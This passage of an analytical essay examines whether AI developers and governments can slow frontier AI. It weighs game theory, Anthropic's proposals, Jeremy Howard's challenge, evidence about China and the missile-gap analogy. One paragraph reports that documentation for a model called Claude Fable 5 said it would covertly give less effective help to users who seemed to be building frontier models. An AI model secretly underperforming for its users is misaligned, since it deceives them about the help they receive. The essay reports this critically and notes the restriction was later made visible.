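Grace's logic is hard to fault, but companies' behavior is still some evidence of what pays, and the commercial rewards are easy to see. Kahn reports that by August Anthropic's annualized revenue had reached $65 billion, more than seven times its level at the end of 2025. Being at the frontier clearly pays, at least until something goes badly wrong. Grace's argument is therefore strongest against people who say that the danger is extreme and that they must race anyway. It also doesn't accuse them of bad faith, since the chess players in the argument sincerely believe they are at a chess tournament.

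An earlier essay, *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022), argues that people make real choices about technology and that the economic forces they face are "feebler than commonly thought". Countries barely pursue human cloning, for example, although Grace knows of no explicit agreement between them. The example is weaker evidence against the claim that one company can't slow down alone, because laws and stigma hold back everybody who might clone a human. If one AI developer slows down by itself, nothing similar holds back its rivals.

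### A slowdown that would suit the leader

The regulatory adviser Eric Miller makes the capture argument in the Washington Examiner. He says that letting the government block models that fail independent tests would hurt developers who give their models away, that complex compliance rules would be manageable for Anthropic but ruinous for a ten-person start-up, and that export controls on chips would hold back China. Anthropic is open about wanting to hold back China, and has written that closing loopholes in the controls and stopping distillation might "lock in a 12-24 month lead".

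The start-up argument is weak for frontier models because ten people cannot pay to build one, and the exemptions Amodei points to would spare smaller firms anyway. Miller also weakens the argument about chips by adding that the controls pushed China into building a formidable chip industry of its own, which would make them a poor barrier to competition. The worry about open-weights models, which anyone can download, is more serious. A company that sells access can add safeguards after a failed test or watch how customers use the model, but a developer can't recall a model that people have already downloaded. Amodei says the rules should "leave room for open-weights models", but whether they would depends on their details.

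In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) notes that Anthropic was "currently winning" when Amodei called for a slower pace in September. It was ahead of OpenAI, had had two profitable quarters and was about to go public. A limit that slowed everyone equally would have kept Anthropic in front. Karpf believes Amodei's concern is genuine but secondary to commercial ambition, since Amodei is "not worried enough to delay going public".

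The timing is weaker evidence of selfish motives than it seems, because people find such motives for the companies that are behind as well. Altman and Musk also welcomed Amodei's September proposal. InfoQ's *真希望谷歌把他们碾碎* (2026), a Chinese report on the reaction to the two companies' November proposals, quotes a user who thinks that Anthropic wants a federal charter like a bank's and that OpenAI is begging for a freeze before its cash runs out. If a leader wants a slowdown to keep its lead, and a laggard wants one to avoid falling further behind, we can infer little from a company's position in the race about why it asks for one.

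The design of a proposed limit is better evidence of whom it would benefit. Amodei wants a law that would stop developers from using a significantly more capable frontier model to improve future models for an initial 60 to 90 days. This would restrict the leading company first. Companies that were catching up might avoid the wait, depending on how the law defined the frontier. A company trying to hold off its closest rivals would be unlikely to choose this rule. Karpf has a better case on compulsory testing and auditing, because Anthropic already does what it wants the government to require, so most of the extra cost would fall on other companies.

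Amodei's general reply is that Anthropic has at many points "given up revenue or substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its principles. The company also hopes to start what Amodei calls a race to the top, in which competitors copy its safety practices to avoid losing staff and customers. Amodei acknowledges that this is compatible with self-interest, comparing the process to Adam Smith's invisible hand.

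### Jeremy Howard's challenge

In June 2026 the AI researcher Jeremy Howard proposed a test for a leading company that says it wants frontier AI development to slow down. The lab with the top-ranked model should agree not to use that model for frontier AI research, while everyone else should have access to it. In the same thread, reproduced in Willison (2026), Howard says he does not want a slowdown himself and would rather open up self-improving AI to as many people as possible.

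When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a passage in the documentation said that the model would give less effective help to users who seemed to be developing frontier language models, without telling them. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic and defended the restriction by saying that it "avoids accelerating the actors most willing to violate these terms" (Fortune, 2026). The AI researcher Nathan Lambert called the passage "appalling", according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*. Anthropic later decided to make the restriction visible to users, but it kept using its best models for its own research.

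Those models are a considerable advantage. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, also from June, describes a March poll of 130 of the company's research staff, who typically estimated that its model Mythos Preview let them produce four times as much as they could without AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. Howard was asking the leader to give up something valuable, so the proposal is a good test of how much the leader wants to slow down.

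As a way to slow the frontier, though, the proposal has a serious flaw. Howard wrote that the frontier would stand still "by definition", but it would do so only until a rival overtook the leader. Suppose the leader is three months ahead and stops completely. A rival working at its usual speed would catch up in three months, or in six weeks if access to the leader's model doubled its speed. The rival would then have the best model and, if it had agreed to the same rule, would have to stop using it for research while the former leader resumed. The two would take turns, and the frontier would keep moving. If the rival had not agreed, the original leader would have given up its position for a delay of six weeks. A leader that only wanted to slow progress would do better to let nobody, including itself, use its best model for AI research.

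Anthropic expected much the same result from stopping alone. In its June essay, it conceded that one lab could pause immediately but said this would mainly "change who the front-runner is". Given how close the companies are, that is probably right about a long pause, but it is not a good reason to refuse a short one, as Anthropic did until November. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that the company will wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research meant to improve future models. It also postponed the main training of its next generation by at least six weeks. Amodei called this "very substantial" in a race where American companies are "rarely more than a few months apart".

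Anthropic therefore does part of what Howard asked, for two weeks per model. The wait is less than a quarter of the shortest period Amodei wants in law, though InfoQ reports that he thinks 14 days is enough to prevent the tightest loop, in which a new model starts improving its successor as soon as its own training ends. Investors do not seem to have been alarmed. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, relays a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares were up about 8% in early trading on the news. Even a 14-day wait means that Anthropic, as a leader, cannot say competition rules out waiting.

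### "If I don't, someone else will"

Much of the claim that AI developers can't slow down rests on an old excuse, "if I don't do it, someone else will." The philosopher Jonathan Glover (1975) observes that most people don't take this excuse very seriously when they consider particular cases, but that it is very hard to rebut for anyone who judges actions mainly by their consequences. If the same thing happens either way, acting and refusing have the same consequences.

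If an AI developer stops, a rival fully replaces it only by building an equally dangerous system as soon as the developer would have. That might happen if the third or fourth company in the field stopped, but it is unlikely if the leader did. A rival already working as fast as it can won't finish sooner because the leader has stopped, and it will finish later if it was relying on the leader for ideas.

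A little arithmetic makes this clearer. Let *L* be the leader's lead in months, *c* the months that the follower saves by copying the leader, and *b* the months that it would gain from the leader's stopping, for example by hiring its researchers and winning its customers. If the leader stops, the dangerous system arrives later by

*L* + *c* − *b* months.

Suppose the leader is three months ahead (*L*), rivals save two months by copying it (*c*), and they would gain one month from new staff and customers if it held back (*b*). The delay from its restraint would be *L* + *c* − *b*, or four months. A developer who argues that rivals would take its place has to believe that *b* is at least as large as *L* + *c*, because only then does restraint achieve nothing. The more easily AI knowledge leaks, the larger *c* is and the weaker this excuse becomes.

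Four months is much less than the year or two that Amodei thinks could greatly reduce the risk, but much more than nothing. Grace suspects that people who think about AI risk tend to round such delays down, as though "if stalling AI can't be forever, then it's essentially zero time", but admits this may be unfair. A company whose restraint would gain four months can still argue that the delay isn't worth what would be lost, but it then has to say what would be lost and by whom, which it could avoid by saying "someone else will".

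A better version of the excuse, which Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy relies on, is that a less careful company would take the leader's place. That harm could outweigh the benefit of a delay of four months, or even twelve. But the company in second place normally takes over, and it is not necessarily the least cautious in the field. The argument therefore depends on whether the leader is more careful than the runner-up, and each is likely to think itself the more careful.

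Every company can also use this excuse at the same time. Three developers can each say truthfully that the other two would carry on, and together they produce an outcome for which none accepts responsibility. Glover partly answers this with what he calls spirals, where one act changes what others do next. The course notes in Pomona College's *Ethical Theory Spring 2021* (2021) give the example of a losing political party. Each lost supporter gives the others less reason to stay, so a vote that cannot win the election may still matter. Glover also discusses whether it can be unfair not to do one's part even when doing it would not affect the outcome. In a sentence that Stafforini quotes, Glover writes that acts of moral independence "help to create a climate where social pressures are less".

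Anthropic can't easily deny that one developer's conduct influences others, because its "race to the top" strategy depends on that influence. Amodei says that when recruits told other companies they had chosen Anthropic for some responsible practice, those companies almost always became more interested in the practice. If Anthropic's good example spreads so reliably while it leads, a leader's decision to slow down should spread a little too, though Amodei may well be right that Anthropic would have less influence after falling behind.

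### Believing what pays

Developers can make self-serving race claims without lying, because people tend to find conclusions that suit them more convincing, which psychologists call motivated reasoning. Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues (1995) demonstrated this in *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* by giving pairs of participants the same file on a lawsuit over a motorcycle accident. One played the injured plaintiff and the other the defendant. Each privately guessed what a judge would award, with a bonus for a close guess, and then the two tried to agree on a settlement, losing money if they took too long.

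Plaintiffs tended to guess higher than defendants. The researchers told some pairs their roles before they read the file and others afterwards. Of the pairs who knew their roles first, 28% failed to settle, compared with 6% of those who found out later, whose guesses were also closer together. Participants guessed in private and earned more for accuracy, so they had no reason to exaggerate, and the biased guesses were probably sincere.

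An executive whose company needs to move fast already has a side when judging the evidence on AI competition. The executive could honestly overestimate how reckless rivals are or underestimate what a delay would achieve. This is a reason to trust the executive's confidence less, but it doesn't make the claim false. Critics have interests too. Gavin Baker, who complained on Sacks's podcast that Amodei was turning the public against AI, is an investor. The possibility of honest bias also explains how Karpf can believe that Amodei is sincere and still not want the AI industry to write its own rules.

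## The case that rivals misread each other, and what is known of China

Two rivals can end up in a race that neither wants, without either lying, if each misjudges what the other wants. In the example below, countries A and B both have stag hunt preferences, so each would most like both to hold back. But A believes that B would most like to race alone. As before, 4 is the best outcome and 1 the worst.

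| Outcome | What A wants | What A thinks B wants | What B really wants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Only A races | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Only B races | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 2 | 2 |

A's only mistake is swapping B's first and second choices, but it leads A to expect that B will race whatever A does. A therefore races too, since racing together is worth 2 to A and holding back alone is worth 1. If B makes the same mistake about A, both race and each get 2 when they could have had 4. They are also unlikely to discover the mistake, because each sees the other racing, as it expected.

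The psychologist Plous called this a perceptual dilemma in *Perceptual Illusions and Military Realities* (1985), and suggested that it described the nuclear arms race better than the prisoner's dilemma did. Plous drew on surveys of the US Senate and of "surrogate Soviet political elites" (people who stood in for Soviet leaders), and on both countries' political declarations.

The Soviet half of this evidence is much weaker than the American half because it relies on stand-ins, who could misread Soviet leaders just as the senators could. Public declarations don't help much, since a government that wanted an advantage would also say that it wanted peace. Senators had some reason to give peaceful answers too. The survey is therefore better evidence of how American politicians saw the arms race than of what the Soviet leadership wanted. Anyone who studies China's intentions in AI from outside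 has the same difficulty.

Plous (1987), in a second paper with the same title, tested whether opening with cooperation could end the competition. Participants played either a prisoner's dilemma or a perceptual dilemma against one of two strategies. One matched the participant's moves throughout, while the other cooperated unconditionally at first and then began matching. Matching alone kept the competition going in both games. The cooperative opening drew significantly more cooperation in the perceptual dilemma than in the prisoner's dilemma. This makes sense because a rival's goodwill corrects the mistake causing the race in a perceptual dilemma, but in a prisoner's dilemma racing is still the better choice even when the rival cooperates.

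On this evidence, a policy of doing whatever the rival does can preserve a misunderstanding indefinitely. The experiment can't show whether any real rivals are in a perceptual dilemma, though, because Plous chose which game people played. The National Institute for Public Policy (2021) doubts that American nuclear restraint leads other countries to hold back, and thinks the idea goes largely unchallenged because few people know Cold War history. If it is right, a generous first step just gives the rival an advantage. So a first step ought to be big enough for the rival to notice but small enough that the side taking it can survive being ignored. Anthropic's 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model for research could be such a step between companies.

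### How talk of a race can start one

In a stag hunt, a country's best choice depends on how likely it thinks its rival is to hold back. If that probability is *p*, and the scores from 1 to 4 are treated as real values rather than a ranking, holding back is worth 4*p* + 1(1 − *p*), or 1 + 3*p*, and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Holding back is better only if *p* is above one half. At 60%, holding back is worth 2.8 and racing 2.6. At 40%, holding back is worth 2.2 and racing 2.4, so the country races, even though only its estimate of its rival has changed.

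Talk can produce a change of that size. Suppose Chinese planners think there is a 60% chance that the United States would hold back if China did. They then hear an American official say that the country can't pause, and judge that remark twice as likely to come from a government that would not hold back as from one that would. The odds of American restraint fall from 60:40 to 60:80, which lowers *p* to about 43%. China now does better by racing. Once it does, American officials can cite its conduct as proof that they were right.

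Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI race for strategic advantage*, considered the dangers of both the race narrative and an actual race. They worried that competition would reward cutting corners on safety and governance and make conflict more likely, and they looked for ways to describe AI development that would encourage cooperation. *Against racing to AGI* adds that a country that races makes its rival more likely to conclude, falsely, that mutual restraint is impossible.

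There is a little direct evidence that race talk can weaken the people in a rival country who would most like to slow down. Samm Sacks, a senior fellow at the think tank New America, was at an AI conference in Shanghai in the summer of 2025 when the White House published its AI Action Plan, which opens by declaring that the United States is in a race for global dominance. In Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, Sacks recalls a Chinese participant saying that the plan made life very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails.

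One anecdote doesn't show that American talk has changed Chinese policy. Governments also know that politicians exaggerate, and they can watch chip orders and data centres instead of speeches. Bessent's remark in September that the Chinese would not pause didn't end contact between the two governments, which were discussing AI again in November. The danger seems greatest when a rival is close to undecided, because a small change in *p* then changes what it does.

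### Whether racing serves a country's own interest

All of this assumes that countries would prefer mutual restraint to winning alone. Several papers from 2025 and 2026 argue that a well-informed country would, even if it cared only about itself.

*The Manhattan Trap* starts from the belief among advocates of racing that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, even over a nuclear power. If so, rivals would see a project to build it as a threat to their survival and might attack its data centres before it was finished. Katzke and Futerman think the country building it could avoid a serious risk of war in only three ways. Its rivals might not understand what was at stake, but advocates of racing assume that they do. The project might stay secret, which is unlikely given its size. Or the rivals might expect to win, in which case the race is close and the country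 could lose it.

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, also oppose racing, but they are less sure that it would lead to a preventive attack. Politicians may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine the United States or China starting a war with a nuclear-armed rival over computing that looks harmless. They think an attack would become more likely if one side's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself. Katzke and Futerman's argument therefore works best against people who already expect a sudden and decisive victory. It is much weaker against a government that wants a steady lead in ordinary AI, and Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that a government can seek a general technological advantage without racing to superintelligence.

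Losing control of the technology is a more general danger. An AI system that could defeat a superpower's armed forces would be just as dangerous to the country that built it. Let *d* be the probability that a country racing alone loses control of its system, *V* the value of winning, and *D* the harm of a disaster. Racing alone is then worth (1 − *d*)*V* − *dD*. If mutual restraint is worth 0 on the same scale, it is the better outcome whenever

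*d* > *V* / (*V* + *D*).

If a government thinks a disaster would be nine times as bad as victory would be good, it should prefer mutual restraint once *d* is above 10%. If it thinks the two are equally large, the threshold is 50%. But a government acts on its own estimate of *d*, so leaders who think loss of control is far-fetched will still want to win alone, even if the argument for restraint is sound.

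Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, treated the danger as a reason to race. He argued in a 2024 essay that a healthy lead would let the United States "cash in" part of it for extra safety work at the critical moment. This is the best answer to the loss-of-control argument, because a country with no lead has no time to spare. Rendall and colleagues reply that it assumes China would not attack first and that the United States would spend its lead on safety, in which they say the Trump administration has shown little interest. That last point may not hold for the next administration, but it shows that anyone who defends racing this way should say in advance when the country would slow down.

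A third argument is that winning may be worth less than it appears. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that rivals could steal the leader's model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or sabotage its data centres, so a clear lead might not bring lasting dominance. Their revised payoff table values mutual restraint at 3 for each side, racing alone also at 3, a joint race at 1, and holding back alone at 0. Since racing alone no longer beats mutual restraint, they conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy, the one that is better whatever the rival does.

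This is true, but it doesn't help much, because on those numbers racing is as good as holding back if the rival holds back, and better if the rival races. A country with the slightest doubt about its rival should still race. The argument therefore needs more, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that cooperation brings further benefits and that a country's restraint makes its rival's more likely. On the second claim, if the rival would hold back with probability *h* when the country holds back, and with probability *r* when it races, holding back is worth 3*h* and racing is worth 1 + 2*r*. If *r* is 20%, holding back is better as long as *h* is above about 47%. So restraint can be the better choice even when the rival is more likely than not to race, but only if the country's own example has a considerable effect.

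Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what a country should do if it were certain that its rival would race regardless, because they think nobody could be certain of that. They also said in July 2025 that no race to human-level AI was under way, since governments were investing relatively little, researchers still moved between countries, and many leading models were free to download. That was a reasonable description then, but the companies have accelerated a great deal since.

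How far apart the countries are also matters. In the model of *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, each of two countries either pauses or races, and racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. Depending on the size of the gap, the prize, the harm and the uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible at all, one of four situations results:

| Situation | What the leader does | What the laggard does |
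|---|---|---|
| Safe Harmony | Pauses | Pauses |
| Trust | Pauses if it expects the laggard to | Pauses if it expects the leader to |
| Subversion | Pauses | Races |
| Preemption | Races | Races |

Preemption is most common when the countries are nearly level, because a country that cuts corners then has the best chance of overtaking. Restraint is therefore less likely if China is catching up. But Bessent's inference that America can't pause because China won't does not always follow. In the Subversion case, the leader expects the laggard to race and still does better by pausing, because it fears a catastrophe and is likely to win anyway. The paper concedes that there currently seems to be limited room for a moratorium (an agreed halt), but argues that there will be more as people come to see the danger as greater. This argument relies partly on American polls and open letters from researchers,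 which don't show how China's leaders see the danger.

### Whether China would refuse to slow down

Bessent claims that China would not pause and that the result would be intolerable. If the Chinese pulled ahead on AI, he said in the remarks Axios quoted, "then nothing else matters". This deserves a serious hearing, because a government responsible for its country's security can't simply hope that a powerful rival will be reasonable, and a wrong guess about China might be impossible to correct later.

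The first point in Bessent's favour is that Chinese developers are good. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke wrote in The Wire China in 2025 that Chinese models had matched the Western frontier by late 2024, and that models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI had since set the world standard for open-source AI. This shows that China could probably take advantage of a long American pause, but not that it would want to. A company that builds good models to sell or give away would behave in much the same way whether or not its government was trying to win a race.

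The distillation of American models is more ambiguous. If Anthropic's accusations are correct, three Chinese companies went to great trouble to copy its models, which suggests that they badly want to keep up, but not necessarily that they want to be first. They would also have less to copy if the leader slowed down, so distillation is at least as much an argument for better security as for speed.

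Chinese statements of ambition are closer to the evidence Bessent needs. In 2017 China's State Council set a goal for the country to become a world leader in AI by 2030. The American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank that opposes a moratorium, points to Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, who announced a roadmap to superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment. In November 2026, *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reported that the Chinese company Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training". Tencent's chief AI scientist called recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". Companies have reasons to sound ambitious to investors, but these company plans make it hard to claim that nobody in China is aiming for superintelligence.

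According to Transformer, China's most comprehensive national plan for AI, the AI+ Initiative, is mainly about using AI across the economy, boosting growth and coping with an ageing population. It does not mention human-level AI or superintelligence. The five-year plan released in March 2026 says only that China will "explore development paths" for general AI. China's main economic planning agency has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet, technologies that benefit a country when it uses them widely, whoever invents them first. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, calls this way of thinking "very instrumental".

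Published plans are decent evidence of China's intentions because officials and companies across the country have to act on them, but they would not reveal a secret programme. It is therefore more telling that the government has not pooled the country's computing power under central control, a step Transformer considers necessary for a serious state effort to build human-level AI. Such an effort would be hard to hide completely, and the government could have started one with whatever chips it had.

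Spending figures are harder to interpret. Transformer contrasts the roughly $2 billion Zhipu has raised with the $13 billion Microsoft alone has invested in OpenAI. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because Zhipu is a start-up, and Alibaba's $53 billion is four times Microsoft's investment. The difference between the countries is still large, since American companies are spending hundreds of billions on data centres. But American export controls limit how many advanced chips China can buy, so low spending might reflect a lack of chips rather than a lack of ambition. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, says that betting everything on computing power would make little sense for Chinese labs because they have fewer advanced chips and less capital. That would explain their present strategy, but we still wouldn't know what they would do with more chips.

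The chip shortage still bears on Bessent's conclusion, because if China can't catch up quickly, the United States can slow down for a while without being overtaken, even if China never slows down. American policy also fits poorly with the idea that only keeping the lead matters. Rendall and colleagues note that Washington has repeatedly loosened its export controls, for example by allowing Nvidia to ship its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions. A government that believed losing the lead would be catastrophic would be unlikely to let its rival buy chips that could help it take the lead.

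Much of the case that China is not racing comes from one researcher. Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote the 2018 warning about race talk, the essay in The Wire China and the paper on which Transformer based much of its article. *Against racing to AGI* and Rendall and colleagues both cite Ó hÉigeartaigh on the same point, so the agreement among these works is weaker evidence than it looks. The view doesn't depend on a single person, though, because Sheehan and others read China in a similar way. The evidence is also ageing. The essay in The Wire China is from 2025 and Transformer's article is from May 2026, before AI began to speed up its own development so noticeably, and Beijing may have learned from that change.

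### Whether China sees the danger

A country that was not racing might still refuse a joint slowdown if it saw nothing to fear. So it matters whether Chinese officials take loss of control seriously, and there are several signs that they do. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that Chinese policymakers have been preparing for some of the risks that Anthropic's researchers warn about. The government has been working on a broad AI law since mid-2023, and a major reform resolution in 2024 proposed a system for overseeing AI security.

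In November 2026, *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's journal of theory, published an essay about an "intelligence explosion". According to jacquesthibs's summary, it warned that AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. Sheehan called its language on existential risk the strongest to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. If the Party's leaders believe this, their estimate of *d* is well above zero, and they have the same reason as anyone else to prefer mutual restraint. But some readers think the essay expresses the journal's own view rather than a change in policy, and it doesn't call for slowing down.

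The planned law is weaker evidence than the essay on this question, because a government can regulate how companies use AI and censor what chatbots write while encouraging the same companies to build more powerful models as fast as they can. The law would show that China is willing to put some burdens on its own developers, which counts against the idea that it will sacrifice everything for speed. Whether the law would slow frontier development depends on its provisions about training and testing the most powerful models.

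On 20 November, the day after meeting Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, President Trump said the two had agreed to "do some joint guardrails" for AI. Bessent added that they had agreed humans should stay involved in military decisions. China's account of the meeting is short and gives little more detail. An agreement to talk requires little of either side, and keeping humans involved in military decisions has no direct effect on how fast anyone develops AI. Still, the agreement is some evidence against the view that China can't be a partner in any kind of restraint, especially as Bessent helped to announce it.

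jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese AI companies have begun to take human-level AI seriously but not superintelligence. If that is right, they are not racing to build superintelligence, but they also see little reason to give anything up to avoid it. If they came to expect superintelligence, they could become more cautious or more competitive, and an American race would give them a reason to compete.

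On balance, the evidence suggests that China has capable developers and some ambitious companies, but that its government has mostly pursued other goals and has lately shown more concern about the danger. This does not support the flat claim that the Chinese won't pause. The best test would be to make Beijing a serious offer to slow down together, on terms each side could check, and see how it responds. Until then, the claim is a prediction. It also doesn't explain well why one American company can't wait a few weeks for another, since Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke are surely right that American companies are racing mainly against each other.

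### The missile gap

The United States has badly misjudged a rival before. After the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite in October 1957, American politicians, journalists and military officers began to warn of a "missile gap", fearing that the Soviet Union would soon have hundreds of intercontinental missiles and a commanding lead. John F. Kennedy made the gap an issue in the 1960 presidential campaign. That August, the United States recovered its first photographs from a spy satellite, and by September 1961 American intelligence had cut its estimate of Soviet launchers to between 10 and 25. According to *A perilous sense of security*, an essay critical of the arms race, the American missile force was dominant for many years after 1957.

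Misreading a rival isn't always an innocent mistake, and several parties gained from this one. Kennedy had a campaign issue, and the US Air Force and its suppliers had an argument for buying more missiles. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged the error by boasting about Soviet missile production, which gave him a reputation for strength that the real arsenal didn't justify.

As in the 1950s, some of the people raising the alarm about Chinese AI stood to gain from it, though they may have believed what they said. According to a New Yorker report relayed by Transformer, Altman warned American intelligence officials in 2017 of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said OpenAI would need billions of dollars of public money to compete. One official came to believe that the claim was "just being used as a sales pitch". Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, told a congressional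 subcommittee that China was spending three times as much as the United States on AI. Scale also won defence contracts.

The comparison has limits. In the 1950s the Americans were wrong about how many missiles the Soviet Union had, but photographs could show the true number. Anyone can test the models that Chinese companies release, so an error of that size about their public products is unlikely today. Outsiders are still uncertain what the companies have built but not released, and what the Chinese government would do if America slowed down. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles, and a photograph of a data centre cannot show what its owners would accept in a negotiation.

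The photographs did not end the arms race either. The Kennedy administration knew by the autumn of 1961 that the United States was ahead, but the country still deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles by 1967.

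## What evidence would tell the explanations apart

The United States kept building missiles after it learned that it was ahead. Its leaders may have feared that the Soviet Union would overtake them if they stopped, or they may have preferred a big lead to any agreement, and the buildup alone doesn't show which. An outsider who watches an AI developer race likewise can't tell whether it is in a prisoner's dilemma or a deadlock, because in both games racing is its best choice whatever its rival does.

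Downs and Rocke (1987) note in *Tacit Bargaining and Arms Control* that an arms race can continue as long as each side prefers mutual escalation to cutting back alone. Many sets of preferences meet that condition, and the two sides may have different ones. Better data on who built what might not show which preferences they have. Lichbach found that one standard mathematical model of an arms rivalry is compatible with the outcomes of both a prisoner's dilemma and a deadlock.

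Fernández Domingos and Han built a computer model to interpret their racing experiment, and it shows on a small scale why the explanations are hard to tell apart. One strategy in the model always chooses Unsafe development. Another starts with Unsafe and then copies its opponent's last choice. Against an opponent who always chooses Unsafe, the two strategies behave identically, although the second would switch to Safe if its opponent did.

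Only a trapped developer, not a deadlocked one, would rather everybody slowed down than everybody raced. A developer can't bring about either outcome alone, so its decision to race doesn't show which it prefers unless a joint slowdown was also on offer.

By May 1955 the United States and the Soviet Union were close to agreement on the main terms of a disarmament treaty, but the talks failed. Evangelista (1990), in *Cooperation Theory and Disarmament Negotiations in the 1950s*, argues from declassified American documents that the United States did not favour an agreement at the time. On that account the talks were a deadlock, rather than a case of two sides that wanted a deal but couldn't trust each other. The offer of a treaty forced American officials to say what they wanted, but only to each other. Evangelista did not obtain the full text of one key memorandum, from the Secretary of Defense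 to the President, until 1989.

### What each kind of developer would do

The table below gives seven tests, with what a developer would do if it were trapped, self-serving or mistaken about its rivals.

| Test | Trapped | Self-serving | Mistaken |
|---|---|---|---|
| A binding rule would slow everyone, including this developer | Supports it | Opposes it or tries to weaken it | Supports it if rivals could not cheat |
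| Outsiders ask to inspect its unreleased models | Accepts, especially if rivals do too | Resists or narrows the inspection | Accepts, but fears leaks to rivals |
| It could offer "we stop if they stop" | Offers, and explains how to check | Avoids the offer or adds impossible terms | Sees little point in offering, but may accept a rival's offer |
| It is safely ahead | Spends some of its lead on safety | Keeps going | Seldom believes that it is safely ahead |
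| A rival slows down | Slows too, or proposes an agreement | Takes the rival's customers | Suspects a trick, but may respond if the slowdown lasts |
| Its managers talk in private | They say what they say in public | They talk more about profit and less about being forced | They fear rivals as much as they say in public |
| It chooses how hard to compete | Does what it must to keep up | Does more than it must | Does what an exaggerated view of its rivals seems to require |

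Matthew Barnett proposed a form of the first test in May 2025, in the comments on Nate Sharpe's post *What if we just…didn’t build AGI?* on the EA Forum, an effective altruism discussion site. Barnett doubted that AI labs were in a coordination trap, reasoning that labs that truly preferred collective restraint would lobby for measures to slow everyone down and move as fast as they could in the meantime. This is a fair test because a company can move fast and still pass it. Barnett knew of no such lobbying, but was writing more than a year before the July petition.

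Barnett also argues that a lab could fail the test without acting in bad faith. The people who run it share the danger, and the main benefits of AI would reach far beyond their company, so they already weigh much of what society as a whole would weigh. If they still go fast, they may think the danger is smaller, or the benefits larger, than their critics do. Barnett calls this disagreement "epistemic, not game-theoretic".

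This argument leaves out the part of the reward that labs don't share, since a company that is slightly ahead can make enormous profits that its competitors get none of. But Barnett is right that some developers may prefer the race for honest reasons. Such a developer would fail the tests much as a greedy one would, and competition wouldn't be the real reason either was going fast. The tests can therefore show that a company prefers to race, but not that it is greedy.

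The table leaves out whether a developer slows down alone when rivals are level, because a trapped developer wouldn't do it either. In the same discussion, Carl Shulman supports an international agreement to govern AI but opposes a pause by the United States alone, which he argues would narrow the American lead and leave less room for safety work later. The two positions are consistent. Another commenter, Larks, replied that a pause might lead a rival country to pause too, or slow it down by leaving it less to copy. Shulman thought the gap would still close. They disagree about how rivals would react, not about whether everyone should slow down.

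A developer's reaction to a rival slowing down is hard to interpret because it depends on the kind of race and the developer's position in it. A developer trapped in a stag hunt should slow down too, but one trapped in a prisoner's dilemma might do so only for fear of retaliation. In the cautious equilibrium that Fudenberg and Koh describe, a firm that is behind always races until it has caught up, while the leader may wait. So a laggard that keeps racing while the leader pauses hasn't shown that it wants a permanent race. Its behaviour is more informative once it has caught up.

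Downs, Rocke and Siverson (1985), in *Arms Races and Cooperation*, studied three ways to calm an arms race: unilateral action, negotiation, and tacit bargaining, in which a country tries to influence its rival through actions rather than words. They asked how well each works under different motives for the race. A strategy that works with only some motives can also be used to test for them. For instance, a rival that matches a visible first step without any agreement or threat is probably in a stag hunt, and one that refuses even a fair and enforceable agreement may well be in a deadlock.

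Most of the tests are much better at identifying self-serving developers than at separating trapped developers from mistaken ones, because trapped and mistaken developers both sincerely say they want a joint slowdown. Telling them apart requires finding out what their rivals want, so the rivals must be tested too. A developer may also be mistaken about its situation rather than its rivals. Acharya and Ramsay model countries that receive unreliable information about how much they would gain by defecting alone, so they can't be sure whether they are in a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt. A developer might likewise race because it overestimates the value of winning. One sign of an honest mistake is that the developer changes its behaviour when it gets better information.

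### Cheap talk and costly signals

Several of the tests depend on whether a company means what it says. Cheap talk is a statement the speaker can make without penalty, whether or not it is true. The economist Robert Aumann argued in 1990 that such talk is particularly unreliable in a stag hunt between armed rivals. Each side wants the other to disarm, whatever it plans to do itself, so a side that plans to stay armed has the same reason to promise disarmament as one that plans to disarm.

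Baliga and Sjöström (2004), in *Arms Races and Negotiations*, show that talk can still help prevent an arms race. In their model, two countries would almost always prefer that neither armed, but the small chance that either one is determined to arm regardless can be enough to start a race. A nervous country arms in case its rival is determined, a slightly calmer one arms in case its rival is nervous, and the fear spreads until everyone arms. If determined countries are rare enough, letting the two exchange messages first can reduce the probability of a race from 100% to almost zero.

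Both the most peaceful and the most aggressive countries send the friendly message, because both mainly want to make the other side less likely to arm. Countries in between, which are anxious to match their rival and would rather know for certain what it will do, send the hostile message. If AI companies behaved like this, a call for a slowdown could come from a company that would honour one or from a company that never would. A company that talked tough might also hold back if it were sure that its rivals would.

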